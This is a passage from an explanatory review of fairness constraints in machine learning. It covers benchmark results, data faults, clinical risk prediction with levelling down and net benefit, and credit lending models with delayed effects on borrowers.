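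The voting results leave out everyone for whom the system made no prediction. On COMPAS with random forests, that would be almost half of the people. On Adult, predictions for the people left out would have been wrong nearly 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a typical single model, which is a good reason not to predict. But someone still has to decide those cases, and their errors could be unequal too.

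Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for variation between models, and that fairness methods are often unnecessary. The first claim seems too broad, because Han and colleagues still found a selection gap of 16.8 points after averaging ten COMPAS runs. Zafar and colleagues found an 18-point gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, whereas Cooper and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else. Differences in the groups and in data preparation could easily affect the measured gaps more than random variation in training.

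The finding also applies only to error rates, and averaging many models won't remove a selection gap that comes from different base rates. Still, the experiment suggests that before researchers credit a constraint with closing an error gap, they should train the unconstrained model many times and check that the gap persists on average.

### When the training data misrepresent the population

Random splits come from the same population, but a bank's records may not represent the people who apply later. Suppose group B has 300 people who would repay and 700 who would default, and the classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. The table shows the rates the bank would calculate from an accurate file and from two faulty ones.

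| Training file for group B | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 31% | 80% | 10% |
| A random half of the repayers missing | 22% | 80% | 10% |
| A random fifth of the repayers recorded as defaulters | 31% | 80% | 16% |

If repayers are missing from the data, the approval rate used by a demographic parity constraint is wrong, but the true positive rate used by an equal opportunity constraint is still correct. If some repayers are recorded as defaulters, the approval rate is unaffected, but the false positive rate used by equalised odds is 6 points too high. These results hold only if the errors are random. If the missing repayers were mostly people with low scores, the true positive rate would be wrong as well.

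*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) compares fairness methods under both kinds of fault, using the same base classifiers and data preparation for every method. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the changed data from differences between the models.

Islam and colleagues measured the effect of other faults in the COMPAS training data. They corrupted the records of half of the African-American defendants and a tenth of the other defendants. In one version, they swapped each person's age and number of prior convictions. In another, they rescaled the conviction counts and added noise to the ages. In the third, they deleted race and outcome values and filled the blanks with standard software.

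In most cases, the accuracy of pre- and in-processing methods fell by 5% to 10%. Methods aimed at demographic parity usually kept their fairness score within 5% of its original value, but the score fell by 8% to 20% for methods aimed at equal error rates. Post-processing was less affected. Its worst losses came from the missing race and outcome values, which reduced accuracy by 2% to 5% and fairness by 5% to 10%. These figures are for whichever of the three faults damaged each method most, so they are closer to the worst case than to typical losses.

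On clean data, accuracy was 2% to 5% lower with post-processing than with other methods that had the same goal. The type of post-processing may explain why this differs from the results of Cruz and Hardt, who found that nothing clearly beat threshold adjustment. The equalised odds method that Islam and colleagues tested changes yes-or-no predictions, whereas Cruz and Hardt adjusted cut-offs on the full scores, which contain more information.

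### Later years in Bristol

Bo and colleagues tested 64 combinations of model, correction and group on each split of the Bristol data. The corrections were effective in three combinations (5%) on the later year and six (9%) on the random split. Chance could easily produce that difference. The clearer finding is that these corrections to the training data rarely worked under either test.

The evidence that the population changed is stronger. Between 2016 and 2022, 58% of the features shifted significantly, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share of pupils eligible for free school meals rose suddenly after the government changed the rules in 2018. Recorded crime dropped during the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, and the training data included those years.

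The data used to define groups can also become out of date. Bristol's figures on race and religion come from a census held every ten years, so a correction may equalise errors between areas according to who lived there several years earlier. Leaving race and religion out of the model did not reduce the neural network's error gap between areas with high and low shares of Chinese residents. On a random split, the gap was 13.4 crimes per 1,000 people with these features and 13.5 without them.

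Populations also differ between places, which is why Ding and colleagues' adjusted models could lose demographic parity in another US state. The two studies show that populations can change enough to undo a correction, but neither tested a hard constraint imposed during training, so they don't show how often one would fail.

### Held-out data, safety margins and robust limits

The simplest remedy is to measure the gap on held-out data, meaning records not used to train the model. Choosing cut-offs on held-out data nearly closed the gap in Narla's student data. Cotter and colleagues' method uses held-out data to set the penalty weights in constrained training.

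A safety margin goes further. Islam and colleagues tested a method by Thomas and colleagues that works as follows:

1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Find the most accurate promising model on the first part.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the model's true gap, with 95% confidence.
4. Accept the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return no model.

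The margin depends on the size of the smallest group. With a true positive rate of 70% and a very large second group, an ordinary one-sided bound adds about 11 points when the small group has 50 relevant people and 2.4 points when it has 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes fewer assumptions, adds about 17 and 4 points respectively. With 50 people, the method could not approve any model under a 5-point limit, even if the measured gap were zero. Withholding approval is inconvenient for a bank, but correct if the data can't show that the model meets the limit.

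The next table gives Islam and colleagues' average results on Adult for logistic regression without a constraint, for the reductions method and for the method with the safety margin. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Selection ratio | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 84% | 0.27 | 9 | 8 |
| Reductions, parity | 80% | 0.90 | 29 | 3 |
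| Safety margin, parity | 72% | 0.98 | 12 | 6 |
| Reductions, equalised odds | 81% | 0.58 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety margin, equalised odds | 79% | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

For equalised odds, the method with the safety margin nearly eliminated both gaps but was 2 points less accurate than the reductions method. For parity, its model was less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 75% of the time and would also satisfy parity. The two methods differ in more than the margin, so the comparison can't show how much of the lost accuracy the margin caused.

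A margin for sampling error doesn't protect against a changed population. A robust constraint tries to do so by requiring the limit to hold for every population within a certain distance of the training data. Suppose up to a share δ of the people who would repay in each group could be replaced by others about whom the bank knows nothing. If the training gap is g, the gap afterwards could be as large as

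(1 − δ) × g + δ

With δ = 0.1, even a training gap of zero guarantees only that the new gap is at most 10 points. To guarantee a new gap of at most 12 points, the training gap must be no more than 2.2 points. No training gap can guarantee a new gap of at most 5 points without further assumptions about who the new people are or how the model treats them. Such a limit is useful only if the developer can rule out most of the ways the population might change.

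### A production classifier at Google

Researchers at Google describe a classifier from a working product in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019). They added a penalty on the absolute correlation between the model's output and group membership. The penalty narrowed the gap in false positive rates for two different groups. It was also more stable than adversarial training, which is consistent with adversarial training's erratic results in the Fair Fairness Benchmark.

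Correlation is covariance divided by the spread of each variable, so shrinking all of a model's scores reduces the covariance but not the correlation. But like covariance, correlation can be zero when groups are selected at very different rates, as in the earlier example of eight people, where the selection gap was 50 points.

The researchers also found that equal opportunity results depended on how they sampled the data, because the groups had very different distributions of examples. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones in both groups. If 10% of group A's cases are hard and 40% of group B's are, the false positive rates are 3.8% and 9.2%. This 5.4-point gap arises even though the classifier treats equally hard cases alike, and it will change if users start to submit a different mix of easy and hard cases. The researchers therefore proposed an evaluation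 that takes difficulty into account.

Unlike benchmark studies, this is evidence that a fairness penalty can work on a model in production. It doesn't show that a hard limit would have held, and a narrower gap in false positives doesn't measure how users fared.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system to select welfare applications for closer investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model, called Smart Check, used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. Before the pilot, the city analysed the model for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, and listed this analysis as an advantage of the new approach.

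*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post, says that the city reweighted the training data after its model had unfairly targeted migrants and men. Reweighting adjusts the data before training, so this was not a test of constrained training. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on its evaluations of real applicants. The investigation's text, published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the city tested the system on live applications and found that it was still neither fair nor effective. The Fund's summary says that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot after the revisions. The city then abandoned the system.

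If the original bias was against men, a bias against women in the pilot would be a reversal. The correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the historical data. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published results without comparing the corrected and uncorrected models on the same applicants. The results do show that checking the corrected model on past records was not enough.

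Amsterdam at least discovered the problem during a pilot. Lighthouse Reports says in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

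## Clinical risk prediction: who gains and who loses

In medicine, the gap between two patient groups can shrink because doctors find more illness in one group or because they miss more in the other. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) measured each group separately in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, so their results show which of these happened. Penalties on unequal error rates generally made predictions worse for every group.

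### Three patient databases

The researchers trained neural networks on hospital and insurance records.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR, Stanford's hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
| Optum, US insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
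| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, more than 3 or more than 7 days in intensive care | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

For each of the 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, the researchers trained a network without a penalty and then with six different penalties, each at ten weights from 0.001 to 10. Each penalty targeted demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, and compared either the groups' average scores or their full distributions of scores. The penalties applied to predicted risks rather than final decisions, so equalised odds here means that patients who have the outcome get the same distribution of risks in every group, and so do patients who don't.

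The study judged predictions within each group mainly by discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the medical term for how reliably a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't, which is what AUC measures. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration means that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome.

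### Worse predictions in nearly every group

Without a penalty, the networks ranked patients by risk much more accurately in some groups than in others. For readmission at Stanford, AUC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients. The networks were well calibrated for all four groups.

Increasing the penalty weight usually shrank the gap the penalty targeted. But with the equal opportunity and equalised odds penalties, AUC fell steadily in nearly every group, and calibration generally got worse. In the readmission test by age, the equal opportunity penalty cut the difference between the age groups' scores from 0.041 to 0.001 on the researchers' scale, but AUC fell sharply at every age. In the readmission test by sex, however, the gap that the same penalty targeted was larger at the highest weight than with no penalty.

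The demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. Some hardly changed AUC and a few improved it. For Black patients in the readmission test, AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. The test data included only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 returned to hospital, so a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.045. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but chance could still explain the gain.

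Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. If 10% of one group and 20% of another have the outcome, giving both an average predicted risk of 15% overstates the risk in the first group and understates it in the second. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. Parity penalties across age groups had a large effect on calibration. Readmission rates for women and men were much closer, at 4.5% and 5.7%, and parity penalties by sex did little damage.

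The study's design may have exaggerated the harm. The researchers chose each network's settings for training without a penalty, then kept those settings when they added the penalty, which favours the unpenalised version. They also note that a hard constraint might achieve the same equality with less harm.

*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018), an earlier study, found similar losses with adversarial training for equalised odds. AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.694 when the model was trained to equalise error rates across age groups. Only the Hispanic and "other" groups saw any improvement. The paper describes calibration as worse in one place and better in another, so its calibration result is hard to use.

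### Levelling down in numbers

Suppose a model detects 80 of 100 ill patients in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. A developer could equalise the true positive rates by reducing detections in A to 60, but total detections would fall from 140 to 120 and no ill patient in either group would be better off.

Other methods can also address the gap. The false-alarm figures in the next table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern. The lower the cutoff is set in a model's risk ranking, the more healthy people the model flags for each ill one.

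| Policy | Detected in A / B | Total detected | Change in false alarms | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 / 60 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower A to 60 | 60 / 60 | 120 | −10 | +10 |
| Meet at 70 | 70 / 70 | 140 | +4 | +4 |
| Raise B to 80 | 80 / 80 | 160 | +52 | +32 |
| At least 70 in each group | 80 / 70 | 150 | +12 | +2 |

Three of these policies give both groups equal rates. A developer who requires equal rates and then picks the most accurate model will choose the one where both rates are 70. Under that policy, ten ill patients in group A miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have received, and ten in group B gain one.

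### The argument that equality constraints do this by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is the normal result of a strict equality constraint. Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, but that rate could be 60% or 80%. Developers usually choose the rate that maximises accuracy. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the prediction is least certain, and every group contains some uncertain cases. The most accurate model that meets the constraint therefore detects fewer cases in the better-served group as well as more in the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that this strategy is optimal when the scores are well calibrated.

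Mittelstadt and colleagues count even the 70/70 policy as levelling down, although B gains from it. They argue that A's loss does nothing for B, since the model could detect 70 patients in B and still detect 80 in A. This argument holds for a test that anyone can have, but not where places are scarce, as in the four public policy problems.

They also tested two popular software toolkits. In Fairlearn, they ran the reductions method on the Adult dataset, using example code from the toolkit's guide but with deeper decision trees. Constraints on selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates each raised the relevant rate for the worse-served group and lowered it for the better-served group. Reweighting in IBM's toolkit had the same effect on the German Credit dataset, but this is weak evidence because the dataset's sex attribute is faulty.

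The toolkit tests show that the better-served group usually loses something, but they don't show that nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that these results alone can't establish whether the losses were necessary. They blame the way researchers report results, because a single figure for the gap between groups doesn't reveal whether one group improved or the other got worse.

### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

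Computer vision provides the clearest measured cases. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties, on the CelebA celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. Averaged over 13 prediction tasks, every existing method tested lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the sex that started with lower accuracy. The gaps in error rates shrank because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

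All but one of the methods also lowered the true positive rate, even though equal opportunity compares that rate across groups. A hospital using such a model would miss more cases of illness, even though the model scored better on fairness.

Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, as in the chest X-ray experiments. Such networks have almost no error gap to correct during training. Adding noise to training or stopping early can still narrow the gap on new images, but it does so by making the network worse for everyone. This explanation covers gaps in error rates in very flexible models, so a logistic regression on patient records may not behave the same way.

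### What equality might be worth

A constraint can help the worse-served group. Women's selection rates rose in the Fairlearn test, and in the four public policy problems, separate cut-offs moved places to people in need who would otherwise have missed out. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that finding more illness in a neglected group can justify some loss of accuracy, but they object to also finding less illness in the other group.

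Some philosophers think that equality is also valuable in itself, so a more equal result is better in one respect even if nobody gains. Critics usually object that abolishing public housing would then count as an improvement, because nobody would have more of it than anyone else. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by also valuing people's welfare.

A more practical defence is that levelling down can lead to something better. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts ruled, with the aim of extending marriage to everyone, including same-sex couples. Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone alike when it closed its public swimming pools, but it did so to avoid opening them to Black residents.

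Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could use levelling down as pressure, by holding down a model's performance for the majority until its owner improves it for everyone else. This seems a poor idea in medicine, because it would lead to missed diagnoses. Refusing to release the model would apply the same pressure more openly. Levelling down is easier to defend when one group's advantage takes something from another, as with college sports budgets, but detecting one person's cancer usually takes nothing from anyone else.

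### Minimum rates

A minimum-rate constraint avoids the problem by changing what the developer asks for:

minimise error subject to r_a ≥ m for every group a

Here r_a is a rate such as the share of ill patients detected, and m is the lowest acceptable value. Lowering a group's rate never helps meet this constraint. In the invented example, a minimum of 70% leaves group A's rate unchanged and raises group B's to 70%. This produces fewer errors and ten more detections than bringing both groups to 70%.

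Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum selection rates on the Adult dataset by adjusting each group's cut-off. As the minimum rose, women's selection rate climbed until it reached men's, and then both rose together. In another test, they raised women's rate only to the level it would reach under ordinary demographic parity, without lowering men's. This was more accurate than ordinary parity but left a gap between women's and men's selection rates.

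Closing the gap completely by levelling up reduced accuracy more than closing it in the ordinary way. The experiment used training data because test data would have made the pattern noisier, so it doesn't show that the minimum would hold for new people. Selecting more people doesn't always benefit them, since a loan that the borrower can't repay may do harm.

A developer can meet a minimum true positive rate by flagging everyone, so the constraint also needs a limit on false alarms or a penalty for each one. Choosing the minimum rate, m, is as much a medical and political decision as a technical one.

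### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach is to make the highest group error as low as possible. Distributionally robust optimisation does this by changing how much each group counts during training. After each step, it multiplies a group's weight by

e^(η × loss in that group)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The number η sets the speed. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.6 and 0.3, and η is 1, the new weights are 57% and 43%. The network then pays more attention to the first group, and the shift continues as long as that group does worse.

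In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested five versions of this method on patient records. They also tried training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from each group, and choosing the settings that worked best for the worst-served group. The data covered 212,140 patients at Stanford and about 52,000 in two intensive care databases.

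Other methods rarely improved on ordinary training on all patients together. In predicting deaths at Stanford, robust optimisation slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 to 89, but it made predictions worse for younger patients when the groups were defined by age. Drawing equal numbers from each group roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065 to about 0.003. No method improved on ordinary training for predicting readmission or deaths in intensive care.

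Part of the difficulty is deciding which group the model serves worst. In these data, average loss mostly followed the death rate, so a group with more deaths had a higher loss even when the model ranked its patients well. Robust optimisation can then concentrate on the sickest group instead of the one with the poorest predictions. The researchers tried correcting for this and using AUC to set the weights, but neither helped much. Some groups were too small for them to rule out modest gains.

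Zietlow and colleagues improved results for the worst-served group on CelebA by creating new training images. Their method blends a photograph with similar ones that share its label, and produces more images for whichever group currently has the lowest accuracy. The table gives averages over 32 tasks. To form four groups, the researchers split each sex by whether the person had the feature in question, such as glasses.

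| Training | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, two groups, ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| 10,000 images, two groups, new images | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| 160,000 images, four groups, ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| 160,000 images, four groups, new images | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-served group both rose slightly, but the gap between groups widened, so the result would have looked like a failure if judged by the gap alone. With four groups, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by more than 6 points and the gap nearly halved, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

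Reweighting existing records can't add new information. Both research teams recommend collecting more data from the groups with poor predictions, and Pfohl and colleagues also suggest recording better features for those groups.

### Net benefit and the choice of cut-off

Accuracy treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, and few doctors would agree. Net benefit weighs them by the cut-off at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If treating an ill patient does good b and treating a healthy one does harm h, treatment is worthwhile when the risk p satisfies p × b > (1 − p) × h. At the cut-off t the two sides are equal, so h/b = t/(1 − t). For N patients, this gives

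net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / N

At a cut-off of 10%, one detected illness is worth nine false alarms. The next table applies this weighting to the invented example and gives the results in units of detected illnesses.

| Policy | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower A to 60 | −18.9 | 0 |
| Meet at 70 | −9.1 | +8.7 |
| At least 70 in each group | 0 | +8.7 |
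| Raise B to 80 | 0 | +14.2 |

Raising B to 80 was the least accurate policy but had the highest net benefit. Levelling down appeared to do little harm only because the developer judged policies by their number of errors.

Net benefit also gives a reason not to equalise error rates. If a model is calibrated in every group, and treatment has the same benefits and harms in each, the same cut-off is best for all groups. Groups with different base rates will then generally have different true and false positive rates. Equalising those rates means moving at least one group's cut-off away from its best value, or making its predicted risks less accurate.

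*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning on the decision to prescribe statins. The researchers predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke and compared groups by race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Training with fairness penalties, or to improve results for the worst-served group, typically gave no group a higher net benefit than ordinary training followed by a sensible risk cut-off for prescribing.

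Pfohl and colleagues state that the result depends on two conditions: records must measure the disease equally well in every group, and there must be enough treatment for everyone above the cut-off. Statins plausibly meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet. If one group sees doctors less often, its illnesses go unrecorded, and a model can look calibrated while underestimating that group's true risk.

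### Gains for every group in diabetes prevention

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, compared what a model does for each group with the group's health beforehand. Their measure is

1 − π + λ × net benefit

where π is the share of the group that will get the disease without treatment, and λ is the proportion of cases that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if it is free of the disease and 0 if everyone in it gets the disease untreated.

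One study used records of 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a predicted risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise programme that prevents 58% of cases. The scores in the table are multiplied by 10,000.

| Ethnic group | No programme | Model with ethnicity as an input | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
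| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The gap between white and Asian people fell from 421 to 373 without a fairness constraint, and every group gained. The groups at highest risk gained most because they contained more people whom the programme could help. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but left both groups worse off because so many of those enrolled didn't need the programme. These benefits are calculated on the assumption that the programme works equally well in every group.

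Leaving ethnicity out of the model cut the gain for Asian people from 55 to 23, because the model then underestimated their risk. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes a similar effect in diabetes screening. If the screening model left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that should benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have one that does them more harm than good.

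Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also examined lung cancer screening when only 3% of people could have a scan. Favouring the most deprived fifth of the population changed that group's score by up to 4.2 points and the overall score by at most 0.8. Some people outside that group lose a scan, but the total benefit hardly changes.

These studies use the cut-off only after training. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) builds it into training with a smooth version of net benefit. This method targets the benefit to the whole population, so a developer would still have to check the benefit to each group.

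### The numbers a study has to publish

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. Only one, the subgroup net benefit used in the diabetes study, concerned clinical usefulness. They also report a continuing dispute over whether models should perform equally in every group or only reach an acceptable minimum in each.

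Some recent studies do report results separately by group. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from 2026, gives results by age and sex for a test set of 77,481. AUC was about 0.81 for both under-65s and older people, and about 0.82 for both sexes. Hospitals admitted 56% of the older patients and 31% of the younger ones, so similar AUCs don't mean similar error rates at a shared cut-off. The study didn't test a fairness constraint, but studies that do could report their results in the same way.

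To distinguish improvement from levelling down, a reader needs the following for every group, with and without the constraint, on the same new patients:

- the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives at the cut-off that doctors would use
- AUC and calibration
- net benefit, with the cut-off and the reason for choosing it
- a confidence interval for the change in each measure

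Each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at a given cut-off matter most, because the group's size, base rate, error rates and net benefit can all be calculated from them. If true positives fall in group A and don't rise in group B, the constraint has levelled down detection. If they rise in both groups, the change in false positives shows whether the model has improved or just flags more people.

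## Lending: from equal approval rates to borrowers' outcomes

Approving a loan can hurt the borrower, unlike detecting an illness, which usually helps the patient. Someone who can't repay ends up in debt with a worse credit record, which makes it harder to borrow again. A constraint that gets more loans to a group can therefore leave that group worse off.

### Seven credit datasets

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared eight fairness methods on seven sets of loan records. The datasets included German Credit, data from lenders in the UK and the Benelux countries, and data that companies had released for public competitions. Each had between 1,000 and 307,511 records and a default rate between 4% and 33%. The study compared applicants under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset, with older applicants.

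Three of the methods were in-processing: Prejudice Remover, adversarial training and the "meta fair algorithm". Only the last imposes a constraint, which requires one group's rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's.

To estimate profit, the researchers assumed that a repaid loan earns the lender 26.6% of the amount lent. They also assumed that 55% of defaults cost the lender nothing, 10% cost the whole loan, and losses on the rest are spread evenly in between, so the average loss is 27.5% of the loan. The table shows average changes relative to unconstrained training. The last two rows show a pre-processing and a post-processing method for comparison. Among applicants close to the cut-off, reject option classification approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the others.

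| Method | Lender's profit | Approval gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice Remover | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Adversarial training | −14% | −9% | −3% |
| Meta fair algorithm | −7% | +7% | +21% |
| Reweighting | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Reject option classification | −31% | −75% | −75% |

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that in-processing gives a good balance between profit and fairness. That seems generous, because the in-processing methods preserve profit partly by leaving the gap in approval rates largely unchanged. Prejudice Remover cut the gap from 43 points to 28 on one competition dataset and from 33 to 21 on another, but changed it by four points or less on the other five. The researchers also chose every method's settings to maximise profit, which favours settings that barely enforce fairness.

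The constrained method hardly had a proper test. The paper reports trying settings from 0.05 to 0.30. If these are the required ratios between the two groups' approval rates, as the paper's formula suggests, even at the strictest setting a lender could comply while approving 90% of older applicants and 27% of younger ones.

The profit figures are also uncertain. Prejudice Remover made more profit than unconstrained training on five of the seven datasets, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 4%. The unconstrained figures are averages over four types of model, while Prejudice Remover is a separate type of model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the fairness method with differences between base models, an error that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier work.

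Kozodoi and colleagues then selected the models with the best trade-offs between profit and the error-rate gap. Among these, reducing the gap to below 20 points cost an average of 4.9% of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35%. The 4.9% figure is less impressive because the average unconstrained model already had a gap below 20 points on three of the seven datasets. The researchers also selected the models by their results on the test data, which makes the trade-off look better than a lender could expect.

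Even a gap of zero on their measure doesn't guarantee equalised odds. Suppose a lender approves 70% of young people who would repay and 80% of older ones, but also approves 30% of young people who would default and 20% of older ones. The lender makes both kinds of mistake more often with young people, but the two differences cancel, so the measured gap is zero.

### How a loan changes a credit score

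Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending decisions do to borrowers. Their model has four steps:

1. Each applicant's credit score gives a probability of repayment, ρ.
2. The bank sets a cut-off for each group and lends to everyone above it.
3. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.
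4. The average change across the whole group, including people the bank refused, shows whether the policy helped.

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. The expected change from a loan is then

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan helps the borrower on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. Between these thresholds, a loan helps the borrower but loses the bank money on average, so a fairness constraint can help borrowers by leading the bank to make loans it would otherwise refuse.

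The following invented example has two groups, of which A is disadvantaged. The bank's profit is in multiples of what it earns on one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Score change per loan | Bank's profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 80% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 0% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying. It approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B, and the average score rises by 10.5 points in A and 42 points in B. Under demographic parity, the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable rate depends on how large A is.

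| A's share of all applicants | Approval rate under parity | Average change in A | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 20% | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| Between a quarter and a half | 40% | +12.0 | +21.0 |
| Less than a quarter | 80% | −3.0 | +42.0 |

If A is the larger group, the bank meets the constraint by refusing good borrowers in B, and A gains nothing. If A is somewhat smaller, its members with a 70% chance of repaying get loans, which raises A's average score. If A is very small, the bank lends to many people in A who are as likely to default as to repay, rather than turn away profitable customers in B, and A's average score falls.

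Equal opportunity can also do harm. In this example, if A makes up less than about a fifth of applicants, the bank would approve 85% of A and lower the group's average score by 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues prove that either criterion can help where the other does harm. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of good borrowers in that group than in the other, despite approving a smaller share of the group overall.

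"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also proves that a bank with no fairness constraint never lowers a group's average credit score if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's score on average. A lender that earns high fees from struggling customers might not meet this condition.

The simulation used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for Black and white Americans. A default meant falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black people's average score. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending had similar effects and did not lower it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to make a profit, so it lent more cautiously, and none of the policies lowered the average.

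The simulation uses real scores and repayment rates, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. It covers only one round of lending. The result shows that parity can harm a group under plausible conditions, but it is not evidence that parity has done so in practice.

Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to the top 40% of A and give up 10 units of profit per 100 applicants in A. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a similar approach that constrains a measure of the later effect during training, instead of the approval rate. Both approaches require predicting how loans affect people, which is harder than counting approvals.

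### Two objections to parity as a goal

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), Hu and Chen analysed how each group's welfare changes as a parity constraint becomes stricter. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), Hu and Chen used a support vector machine and limited the difference in welfare between two groups. They found that lowering this limit can make both groups worse off.

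This can happen because the constraint limits only the difference between the groups' approval rates. Suppose a lender's most accurate model approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B. If the limit falls from 20 percentage points to 10, the most accurate model that complies might approve 40% of A and 50% of B. If the loans would have helped these applicants, both groups are worse off. The result shows that stricter constraints can harm both groups, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

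Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a more basic objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that unequal rates are often a poor sign of unfair treatment, because the rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. In the lending example, the unconstrained bank treats people with the same chance of repaying alike, but it approves 29% of the people in A who would repay and 88% of those in B, because most of A's repayers are in the riskier bands. The bank has to apply a different standard to each group to equalise these rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think it is usually better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly.

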